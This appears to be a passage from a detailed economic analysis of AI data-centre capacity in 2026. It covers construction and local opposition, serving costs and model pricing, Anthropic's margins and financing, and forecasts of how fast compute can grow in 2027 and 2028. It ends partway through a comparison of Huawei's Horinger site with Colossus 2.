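Skilled labour is harder to secure in advance. Abilene needed nearly 5,000 workers at its peak, according to Converge Digest, and cloud companies have paid inflated wages and provided housing there. SemiAnalysis expects 62 GW of new American capacity in 2028, which would require about 260,000 workers at Abilene's ratio of workers to gigawatts if every site peaked at once. The sites will peak at different times, and smaller ones may need a different ratio, but electricians and pipefitters take years to train, so developers will compete for many of the same people.

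Prefabrication reduces this need by moving work from the site to a factory, where one crew can build the same power or cooling module many times. But as the Nebius site shows, the modules still have to arrive on time, and workers still have to connect and test them.

### Local opposition

Sixteen American data centre projects stopped after local resistance in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to a count by the firm Relae reported in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments rejected seven of the 16 and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae values the lost investment at $64 billion. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, that would pay for about 2.5 GW of data centres with chips, or about 6 GW without them.

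Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that opposition mostly stops projects that are still only plans. Legislators in twelve states had introduced bills for a moratorium, a temporary ban on new construction, but the places that adopted one had few serious projects. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide moratorium, but the state had less than 5 MW of data centre capacity planned.

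Opposition can still delay a well-funded project by years. Oracle's Stargate campus in New Mexico was to run on its own gas turbines from late 2026. State regulators found that one of its two power plants could emit twice the nitrogen oxides its permit application allowed for, and they received about 7,155 comments. The developer switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but need the same new gas pipeline. The state had refused to let that pipeline cross its land. In June Oracle still promised delivery in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expected no power before 2029.

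Ballot measures on data centres dominated the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, according to McLaren of Planetizen. The outlet reports that Texas, Ohio and Georgia all changed party control, but that local data centres had a mixed effect on the vote in rural counties. Candidates who opposed data centres claimed victories across the country, according to DCD's *Anti-data center candidates claim victory across the US in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026).

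Two weeks later Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reported an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk after the elections, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. This is about three times what SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028, so much of it was unlikely to open this decade anyway. (It also has nothing to do with the 190 GW in Sightline's worldwide list.)

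The elections should have little effect on capacity due in 2027. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, estimate that about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due that year in the 20 leading states is already under construction. Most of the capacity due in 2028 isn't, and they call a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to it. Capstone expected the state's audit to do little harm to projects that answered its questions, but it made that forecast, in *This Year’s Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message*, before the vote.

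### Grading an announcement

Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has at least two of these, and preferably all three: secured land, a definite power source and approved permits. The grades below extend that test to later stages. The percentages are rough judgements, not measured rates.

| Grade | Evidence | Chance of opening within six months of the stated date |
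|---|---|---|
| Speculative | An announcement, with no proof of land, power or permits | Under 5% |
| Early | One or two of the three | 10% to 25% |
| Committed | All three, a customer, and deposits paid on major equipment | 50% to 70% |
| Advanced | Roof on, cooling equipment arriving, power connection under construction | 75% to 90% |
| Nearly certain | Cooling and power installed, racks arriving | Over 95% |

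A project that lacks one essential should stay in the early grade, however advanced the rest looks. The New Mexico campus had a tenant, ample funding and foundations in place, but it belongs in that grade because it had no gas supply.

A forecaster should use more than one kind of source to estimate when a data centre will open. Permits show what a developer intends, and satellite images show what it has built. Neither shows whether the racks are running, so the forecaster also needs the customer's own statements or clues such as a full car park. Comparing the stated date with the time such work normally takes also helps. For example, in June 2025 APR Energy announced a 400 MW Texas campus with a first phase due in early 2026, but the company was still looking for a developer and customers.

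Suppose a region has 10 GW of data centre capacity announced for next year, of which 2 GW is nearly certain, 2 GW committed and 6 GW speculative. Weighting these by probabilities of 95%, 60% and 3% gives about 3.3 GW. The actual result could be well below that, because a single problem, such as a statewide permit freeze or a shortage of one transformer part, would delay many of the committed projects at once.

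## Working out cost, price and who gets served

Computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 costs its owner about $1.50 an hour at a large new site that runs constantly. Nine-tenths of that pays for equipment, buildings and interest. At that rate, the million-user service costs about 2.5 cents an hour per user when inputs are short, and almost a dollar if everyone submits a new 128,000-token document. Prices can be far above these costs while chips are scarce. Anthropic's accounts suggest that a model maker can earn margins close to those of software companies, but it still needs more hardware for every customer it adds.

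### The cost of an hour

Epoch AI estimates that the data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 for each H100-equivalent, or $1.14 an hour over five years of constant use. Interest, power and staff add about 40 cents:

| Cost of one H100-equivalent | Per hour |
|---|---|
| Equipment and buildings, $50,000 over five years | $1.14 |
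| Interest at 7% | $0.25 |
| Electricity, 1.57 kW at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.13 |
| Staff, 1,000 people at $150,000 a year each | $0.02 |
| Total | $1.54 |

The 1.57 kW is the site's 1.1 GW divided by 700,000. The interest rate lies between the 5.75% and 8.5% that investors charge on two parts of a loan for Anthropic's chips, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The electricity price and staffing are assumptions, but doubling both would raise the total by only 10%.

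Two other assumptions matter much more: how long the equipment lasts and how much of the time it has work to do.

| Lifetime | Always in use | In use 60% of the time | In use 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $2.33 | $3.88 | $7.75 |
| Five years | $1.54 | $2.57 | $5.14 |
| Seven years | $1.21 | $2.02 | $4.03 |

22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, assumes 60% utilisation in estimating Anthropic's revenue. A laboratory can raise utilisation by running experiments at night, when customer demand is lower. Lifetimes are harder to judge than utilisation. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data centre's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and the building outlasts it. Spreading the remaining 20% of the cost over twenty years would cut the $1.14 to $0.97.

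Chips usually lose their value before they break. A dollar buys 49% more AI computing each year, so in a normal market the rent for an existing chip should fall by about a third a year. An owner who expects that can't count on a flat $1.39 an hour to cover capital and interest. Recovering the $50,000 in five years takes about $2.50 an hour in the first year, because the rent will fall to only 50 cents by the fifth. The owner will still keep the chip running as long as it brings in more than the roughly 15 cents an hour that power and staff cost, unless the site is short of power and a newer chip could use that power better.

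### The cost of an answer

A GB200 rack does arithmetic about as fast as 182 H100s, so at $1.54 per H100-hour it costs about $280 an hour. The table applies that rate to the running example and assumes the racks are always in use. The last column covers the whole request, including the input.

| Million-user service | Racks | Cost per user per hour | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
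| 8,000-token inputs | 88 | 2.5 cents | $0.20 |
| The same, scaled up from the SemiAnalysis test | 350 | 10 cents | $0.78 |
| 128,000-token inputs, 95% reused | 1,260 | 35 cents | $2.81 |
| 128,000-token inputs, all new | 3,500 | 98 cents | $7.80 |

These costs may be up to 40% too high, because New Carlisle runs on Amazon's own chips. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, a GB200 rack and its share of the site would cost about $5.4 million, not the $9.1 million implied here. But at 60% use, every figure rises by two-thirds.

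A single 1,000-token answer to a short request therefore costs between 0.02 and 0.13 cents, depending on the number of racks and how busy they are. List prices for the same request are higher:

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Price of the example's request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, at launch | $1 / $6 | 1.4 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July 2026 | $0.20 / $1.20 | 0.28 cents |
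| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 2.6 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 5.2 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | 13 cents |

The Luna prices come from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and the Claude prices from Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Output costs five or six times as much as input. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) attributes this to the difference between prefill and decode.

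The gap between Kimi K2.6's cost and these prices is not all profit, because the Claude and GPT models may cost more to serve and their prices also have to cover research, free users and sales. But OpenAI cut Luna's price fivefold about a month after announcing the model, and the cost of serving it can hardly have fallen that fast. Either the old price was far above cost or the new one leaves little or no margin. Woolf points out that, without the cut, Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which suggests that competition set the new price.

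### Gross margins

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying the product, which excludes research, marketing and administration. For a software company that cost is mostly hosting and customer support, and for a model maker it is mostly the computing used to answer customers' requests. Tunguz, a venture investor, found a median gross margin of 76.1% at 69 public software companies in January 2026, with half of them between 68.7% and 81.2%. Their median net margin, after all costs, was slightly below zero.

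The best evidence for AI comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public and updated with third-quarter results a week later. The figures below come from *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Sacra, Tully and Parekh, 2026). Some are differences between published totals.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
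|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.40 |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.69 |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

As Sacra notes, this ratio doesn't establish a gross margin, because the compute includes training and experiments. The margin depends on how much of the compute served customers:

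| Share of compute that served customers | Margin, second quarter | Margin, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 84% | 81% |
| Half | 76% | 71% |
| Two-thirds | 68% | 61% |
| All | 52% | 42% |

Other direct costs would lower these margins somewhat. The margin given in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* fits only the top of the table. If it measures revenue against the cost of serving paying customers, less than a third of Anthropic's compute went to serving them. This is plausible, since serving took about a third of the industry's AI power in 2025. Before the filing, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%, which was probably too low, because 52% of revenue was left even after subtracting all compute costs, including research.

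One AI company has therefore probably earned software-like margins already, at least for one good quarter. Hardware-heavy businesses can also stay profitable for a long time. According to Tunguz, Amazon's cloud division has kept an operating margin of 25% to 38% for a decade while renting out much the same processors as its rivals.

The sceptics have a better case when they doubt that such margins will last. OpenAI has been undercutting Anthropic, and customers do switch. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reports that in May Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of hundreds of engineers at the software firm Rippling and OpenAI's did 16%, and that the positions have since reversed. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) argues that models anyone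 can download also limit what the laboratories can charge. *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* (Muppidi) reports that both companies have earned less on each dollar of sales than they expected.

Prices can fall without reducing margins. 22V Research estimates that Anthropic's average price falls from $1.75 to $1.00 per million tokens while its annual revenue per gigawatt rises from about $22 billion to at least $29 billion. This requires each gigawatt to handle 2.2 times as many tokens.

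Leaving research out of the margin also raises it more for model makers than for most software companies. A software firm typically spends 15% to 25% of revenue on research and development. If half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute went to research, that compute took 29% of revenue, before any salaries. This spending is hard to cut, because a laboratory that stops training new models soon loses its customers to those that continue. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which counts research but leaves out share-based pay and some donations, was 15%.

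### High margins and marginal cost

A high margin does not prove that one more user costs little to serve. Suppose a chip costs its owner $3.50 an hour and its rental price rises from $4.40 to $5.04 an hour. The owner's margin rises from 20% to 31%, but serving ten times as many customers would still take ten times as many chips.

A price cut like Luna's can therefore affect two companies with the same 76% margin very differently. A model maker that spends $24 on computing for every $100 of sales would, after an 80% cut, receive $20 for the same work and lose $4. More customers would increase the loss. A software company's $24 in costs barely rises with use, so extra customers could make up for the lower price.

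Firms that resell other companies' models need separate treatment because their main cost is the model maker's price. If a legal-research service charges $100 and pays $60 for tokens, its gross margin is 40%. If the model maker spends $18 on computing to supply those tokens, its own margin is 70%, and the two firms together keep $82 of the customer's $100. The reseller's low margin is a poor guide to the cost of computing, but it gives the reseller a strong reason to switch suppliers or run its own model. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5.

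### What providers do when they run short

The shortage has raised chip rents as well as memory prices. CNAS reports that in spring 2026 the H100, a 2023 chip, cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, although at the normal rate of progress a three-year-old chip should rent for about 30% of its original price. The rent for Nvidia's newer B200 rose about 15%, from about $4.40 an hour in January 2026 to more than $5.04 in mid-March. Short-term capacity was still expensive in the summer, when Anthropic bought $5 billion of it and blamed that purchase for most of the fall in its third-quarter margin.

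Model makers have been slower to raise list prices, perhaps because rivals would take their customers. They have limited use instead:

| Date | Company | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was limiting use and holding back new features and models for lack of compute |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Tighter limits for subscribers at peak hours, 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays |
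| April 2026 | Anthropic | Heavy users of other companies' agents lost access through flat-rate subscriptions |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Large customers were reported to lose their discount on reaching the limit in their contract |

*Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (Parekh, 2026) describes the last two. The running example shows why flat rates disappeared first. An agent that runs continuously, with 95% of its input reused, costs about 35 cents an hour. A $20 monthly subscription would cover 57 hours of that, or less than two and a half days. Someone who spends ten minutes a day waiting for short answers costs about 13 cents a month.

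Providers need much less hardware when they answer more slowly, as the SemiAnalysis tests showed. They can offer slower service openly, as Anthropic does with its discount on work that can wait. They can also use price to steer customers to smaller models. Fable 5.1 costs five times as much as Sonnet 5.5, so few people will use it for routine jobs. CNAS adds that a company may train smaller models than it wants or cut its research. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in April 2026 that the most intense discussions inside the company were about which teams get compute.

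A limit does not always prove a shortage. Anthropic ended discounts at the contract limit shortly before selling shares, when higher revenue was especially welcome, and OpenAI was cutting prices at the same time. The two companies had made different bets on capacity. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic underestimated how fast demand would grow.

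Rationing favours customers who spend a lot and commit early. Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers brought in 74% of its revenue in the year to September 2026, or about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million customers paid about $230 each. Academic researchers are in an even weaker position. Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives them computing power. The largest technology companies planned to spend about 23,000 times as much that year.

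### How companies pay for the capacity

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it in AI infrastructure, according to CNAS. Model makers mainly rent what these and other companies build. Anthropic's own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, and its free cash flow, the cash from operations minus capital spending, was about $3.45 billion. In the first nine months of 2025, its operations had used up $2 billion. OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

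Renting doesn't remove the risk, because the contracts are long. By November Anthropic had promised to pay about $895 billion, half of it before 2031 and nearly all the rest by 2045. Tully found that it can't cancel 70%, by value, of its seven largest deals. Its customers had promised far less, with $13.8 billion in contracted revenue still to be earned. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the fixed payments would squeeze its margins if demand slowed.

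Outside lenders supply much of the money through companies set up for a single deal. Epoch AI describes one such company, which borrowed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. The company releases the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, leases the racks to Anthropic for five years, and repays the debt from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, lenders can sell the racks, and Broadcom, which supplies them, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders of that $30 billion earn about 5.75% interest on most of it, while the lenders of the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't cover, earn 8.5%. Similar deals raised $15.2 billion for five data centres, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

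Anthropic announced this programme when its annual revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for the leading laboratories, but the guarantees move the risk to suppliers without reducing it. Broadcom would have to pay when Anthropic was in trouble, which is probably also when used accelerators would sell for least and new ones would be hardest for Broadcom to sell. Financing is already harder for weaker borrowers. Patience reports that rising interest rates hurt CoreWeave, a cloud company that relies heavily on debt.

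### The case that companies are overbuilding

If all of the $700 billion went into sites like New Carlisle, the owners would need about $190 billion a year for five years to cover their costs, and another year of the same spending would double that. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's sales were running at about $80 billion a year at the end of October. Some of the new capacity will improve search and advertising instead of earning money directly, but the rest depends on customers, not all of whom are satisfied. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain consultancy survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% reported that AI had cut costs by less than 10%. Altman called the concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that some companies "pull the risk dial too far."

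Anthropic's revenue growth has also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Its commitments average roughly $116 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at $80 billion a year, Anthropic would be $36 billion a year short before paying any staff. If it could cancel 30% of all its commitments, as it can in its largest deals, doing so would reduce them to about $81 billion a year, which would still use up all its revenue.

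The main reply is that companies have so far built too little. Executives at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all said between October 2025 and April 2026 that they were short of capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reached the same conclusion about the whole industry, despite its record spending. Executives have reasons to exaggerate demand, as does Nvidia's chief executive, who sells the chips and said that twice the compute would bring AI companies four times the revenue. Rents are stronger evidence of demand because customers pay them. Also, a 47% rise in a quarter, if repeated for a year, would still be more than a fourfold rise, and Anthropic would need less than a twofold rise to cover its commitments and its other costs.

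The reply is convincing for 2026, since a company doesn't pay extra for $5 billion of short-term capacity when capacity is plentiful. It is much weaker for 2028 and later, when new fabs will open and many of the long contracts will be in force, because a shortage today is poor evidence of demand then. If too much capacity did arrive, rents could fall towards the 15 cents an hour that a chip costs to run, because the owners would already have paid the other costs. Lenders and suppliers would lose heavily, while people now facing usage limits would get far more computing for their money, at least until the equipment wore out.

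## Forecasting how fast deployment can grow

The computing power of the world's working AI chips will probably double in 2027 and again in 2028, somewhat slower than its recent growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Processors and buildings with power look about equally scarce in 2027, and processors look scarcest in 2028. The amount of work the chips will do is much harder to forecast because it depends mostly on efficiency gains.

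### Total capacity and yearly additions

The total computing power in use (the stock), which users depend on, can grow at a different rate from the amount added each year (the flow), which factories and power companies have to supply. Juniewicz and You found that the flow has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the flow grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026.

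Epoch AI's earlier growth rates, 3.3-fold and 3.4-fold a year, are for the stock, which grew faster than the flow because it started from very little in 2022. If the flow keeps growing at a constant rate, the stock's growth rate will approach it. A forecaster who still uses 3.4 will expect the stock to grow almost twelvefold in two years, while one who uses 2.5 will expect it to grow about sixfold.

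Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. About 16 million of these were working if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The next table starts from 16 million and continues the 2.5-fold trend.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | Sold in the year | Total sold by year-end | Working at year-end |
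|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 16 |
| 2026 | 29 | 49 | 39 |
| 2027, on trend | 73 | 123 | 98 |
| 2028, on trend | 183 | 306 | 243 |

### The smallest-input method

A trend can't continue if the factories and power stations behind it don't grow fast enough. To check, a forecaster converts the supply of each input into H100-equivalents and takes the smallest:

Capacity added in a year = smallest of (processors, memory, power)

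The supply to count in a forecast depends on lead times. Chips deployed in 2027 come from wafers that TSMC starts between about spring 2026 and spring 2027, so a fab that opens in late 2027 can't add to the number of deployed chips until 2028.

AI gets roughly 70% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in the period that matters for 2027, or about 770,000. One wafer yields about 57 H100-equivalents if used for Rubins and 35 if used for TPUs. An average of 45 gives 35 million H100-equivalents. If older production lines add 15 million, about half of all sales in 2026, the total is 50 million. For 2028, if new fabs raise 3 nm output by a quarter, AI gets 86% of it, and better designs raise the average to 55 per wafer, then adding 20 million from the older lines and the 2 nm process gives a total of 85 million.

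For memory, the result depends on which accelerators use it. The accelerators in a GB300 rack carry 115 gigabytes of HBM per H100-equivalent. Rubin carries only about 32, because its arithmetic has grown far more than its memory. Buyers wanted 4.3 exabytes of HBM in 2026. If makers supply 5.2 exabytes for the accelerators installed in 2027, that is enough for about 75 million H100-equivalents with a likely mix of chips. If they supply 6.5 exabytes for 2028, it is enough for about 100 million, because Rubin Ultra carries more memory for its arithmetic than Rubin. (H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, so this unit makes Rubin look better than it is at decode.)

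Forecasters also need to convert between computing power and electrical power. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that one H100 and its share of the site's other equipment draw 1.7 kW at peak. GB200 racks need about 1.15 kW for the same computing power, and continued improvement would bring this to about 0.8 kW in 2027 and 0.57 kW in 2028. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a total of over 10 GW, or about 0.67 kW per H100 equivalent. That is close to the H100's rating of 0.7 kW, so the total probably covers only the chips and would lead a forecaster to plan sites that are too small.

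SemiAnalysis expects about 34 GW of new American data-centre capacity in 2027, counting only the leading states, and 62 GW in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. If that share holds and 85% of new capacity is for AI, the world can power another 50 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 130 million in 2028.

| Millions of H100-equivalents added | 2027 | 2028 |
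|---|---|---|
| Processors | 50 | 85 |
| Memory | 75 | 100 |
| Power and buildings | 50 | 130 |
| Recent trend, for comparison | 58 | 146 |

The same conversion helps check the dispute over delayed data centres. If this trend holds, the 23 million H100-equivalents that come into use in 2026 will need about 26 GW worldwide, including 19 GW in the United States. The US figure is close to the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expected and well above SynMax's 10 GW. If SynMax is right, many chips must be unused until new buildings are ready, or have been installed in older ones.

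### Three cases for 2027 and 2028

Taking the smallest of several uncertain estimates gives a result that is too high on average, because the forecast fails if any one input disappoints. For two independent estimates with the same mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, both normally distributed:

Expected smaller value = *m* − *s* ÷ √π

In 2027, processors and power each allow 50 million. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 12.5 million and the errors are independent, the smaller of the two will average about 43 million. The errors are probably not fully independent, because TSMC checks its customers' building sites before it expands, so 45 million is a reasonable estimate. The same reasoning lowers the 2028 estimate from 85 million to about 75 million.

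In the low case, 30% of the data-centre capacity due in 2027 opens late, and the new fabs contribute almost nothing in 2028. In the high case, the 2.5-fold trend continues. The totals are rounded.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added in 2027 | 35 | 45 | 58 |
| Added in 2028 | 55 | 75 | 146 |
| Working at the end of 2027 | 75 | 85 | 100 |
| Working at the end of 2028 | 130 | 160 | 245 |
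| Growth a year from the end of 2026 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |

The high case for 2028 needs more of all three inputs than the estimates above allow. Even if TSMC made enough processors for 146 million, memory would limit the total to about 100 million.

Efficiency then turns hardware into work. Suppose the ability of the model stays fixed and the service can move to a smaller one. The price studies that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, and Roodman and Bye made imply yearly gains of about 1.1-fold, 2.3-fold and ninefold once better chips are left out. With 2.5-fold as the middle value, the amount of work grows as follows over the two years:

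| Growth in work, end of 2026 to end of 2028 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hardware estimate varies | 20-fold | 25-fold | 39-fold |
| Only the efficiency estimate varies | 5-fold | 25-fold | 320-fold |
| Both vary | 4-fold | 25-fold | 500-fold |

The forecast is therefore far more sensitive to the assumption about efficiency than to any assumption about fabs or power stations. But for customers who always want the newest and largest model, supply grows at a rate closer to the hardware's.

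New information should also change the hardware estimate for 2027 less than the one for 2028. By December 2026, TSMC has started most of the wafers for accelerators that will enter service in 2027. A developer can still order gas engines in time for 2028, but a company that starts building a fab now won't get its first chips until 2029 or 2030.

### Token supply against demand

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the supply of tokens with the demand for them. It estimated that the GB200 and GB300 racks could supply between 500 million tokens a second with long inputs and 20 billion with short ones, and that demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. At the extremes of these ranges, supply could be anywhere from 100 times demand to one-eighth of it.

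Epoch AI based its demand range on figures for Meta and Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converted to about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens at Kimi K2.6's price. Epoch AI then assumed that all of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily would use it at these rates.

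The upper end is implausibly high as a measure of current demand. If 14 million engineers spent $300 a day, they would spend about $1.5 trillion a year, nearly 20 times Anthropic's annual rate of sales at the end of October. Apple's $300 is also a ceiling for some staff, not an average. The lower end is more plausible, though Meta probably uses AI more heavily than most employers. The estimate also leaves out everyone who isn't a software engineer, which makes it too low. Estimates of the number of engineers in the world range from 20 million to 50 million.

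Epoch AI's evidence that demand grows tenfold a year comes from counts of the tokens that Google and other providers processed, so it leaves out demand that providers lacked the hardware to serve. The counts also combine tokens from small and large models, and they cover a period when prices and input lengths changed.

Providers processed those tokens, so supply measured the same way must have kept up. Hardware grew about threefold a year over roughly the same period, so each unit of hardware handled about three times as many tokens each year, close to the 2.5-fold efficiency gain in the middle case. Smaller models, better serving and the use of previously idle chips could all have contributed. If hardware now doubles each year and efficiency keeps improving 2.5-fold, the number of tokens will grow about fivefold a year, half the earlier rate.

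A slowdown in token growth in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that customers had lost interest. Chip rental prices are a better guide to demand. If they rise while token growth slows, limited supply is holding back use. If both fall, demand is probably weakening.

### How earlier forecasts fared

In 1999 the energy writers Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted that computing would use half of America's electricity within one to two decades. In 2023 data centres used 4.4%. Home and office computers, which that figure excludes, use far too little to make up the difference. Huber and Mills had extrapolated the growth in equipment but missed most of the gains in efficiency.

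Epoch AI's August 2024 forecast used the smallest-input method for a narrower question, the largest training run that developers could carry out by 2030:

| Limit | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power spread over many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

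Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible, and that power was likely to run short first and chips next. CNAS found that power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production became the tightest in 2026. This matches the forecast order but supports the forecast only modestly. Epoch AI's ranges for power and chips overlap almost completely, so it can't have been very sure of the order. It was also forecasting the limit on one giant training run in 2030, not on total capacity in 2026.

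Epoch AI's estimate of the power supply already looks too low. Its central estimate was that American data centres would grow by 50 GW between 2024 and 2030, but SemiAnalysis's figures for 2026 and 2027 alone add up to 55 GW. Even if a third of that opens late, the country will pass Epoch AI's figure years early. Epoch AI did say that anyone willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power within three to five years, and developers have roughly followed that route.

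More recent forecasts have had mixed results:

| Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| TSMC, April 2026: supply will catch up with demand in 2027 | In October its chief executive could no longer say whether the gap would narrow |
| CNAS, May 2026: chips will stay short through at least the end of the year | Correct so far |
| Epoch AI, May 2026: capacity will grow 3.4-fold a year | The latest measurement of additions is 2.5-fold |
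| Epoch AI, May 2026: tokens from large models will cost more | OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices, though Anthropic also tightened limits on use |

The scarce input has changed repeatedly because buyers spend on whatever is holding them back. TSMC expanded advanced packaging capacity when it was short in 2023, and developers bought turbines and fuel cells when grid connections were short. Sam Altman has said that the bottleneck "goes back and forth", and CNAS describes how one shortage can cause the next. A company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, so chip makers have less reason to expand, and chips run short once the power arrives.

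How quickly a shortage ends depends on the lead time for new supply. Gas turbines take months to install, but a fab takes years to build. A forecaster who finds a limit should therefore estimate how soon more spending could remove it before assuming it will last. The 1999 prediction failed partly because it looked up to twenty years ahead, long enough for almost everything about the equipment to change.

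### What could run short next

There is a good case that power will be the next limit in 2027. In the estimates above, powered buildings are as scarce as processors, and SemiAnalysis expects the American grid to have no spare capacity by then. The case is weaker for 2028 if on-site generation grows as SemiAnalysis forecasts. Power would then become the limit again only if there were large delays. If 40% of the capacity due in 2028 were delayed, there would be enough power for about 78 million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than the supply of processors would allow.

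One reason to think processors will limit growth is that TSMC can't open a fab much earlier than planned. Its chief executive has said that the company's wafer supply, not electricity, is the bottleneck. Which part of an accelerator is scarce can still change. Epoch AI found that packaging and HBM, not processor dies, limited production in 2025, and the 3 nm lines filled up only late that year.

Memory could easily become the limit on deployment in 2028. Memory makers currently earn more from a wafer of ordinary DRAM than from a wafer of HBM. If they kept HBM output at 4.3 exabytes, that would be enough for only about 66 million H100-equivalents that year.

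Money would matter most in the high case. Ignoring changes in profit margins, the spending that a forecast requires grows as follows:

Growth in spending = growth in capacity added ÷ growth in computing power per dollar

Computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, so adding 2.5 times as much capacity each year as the year before takes about 1.7 times as much money. The largest cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. It expects the whole industry's spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Two more years of 70% growth would bring annual spending to about $2.8 trillion. The spending already absorbs most of the operating profits of the companies leading the expansion, so to sustain that growth they would have to borrow far more or start earning far more from AI.

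The middle case needs much less, roughly $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028. Lenders and customers could probably supply that if AI revenue keeps growing at anything like its recent pace. Finance is therefore unlikely to limit deployment in 2027, but from 2028 a loss of confidence could reduce orders well before factories reach full output.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

China has plenty of electricity and few advanced chips, so it is a useful test of whether power or processors matter more. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia with Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest AI data centre. They counted cooling units on satellite images to estimate each building's power, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. The details below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei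 Horinger* and *Colossus 2*.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1.11 million |
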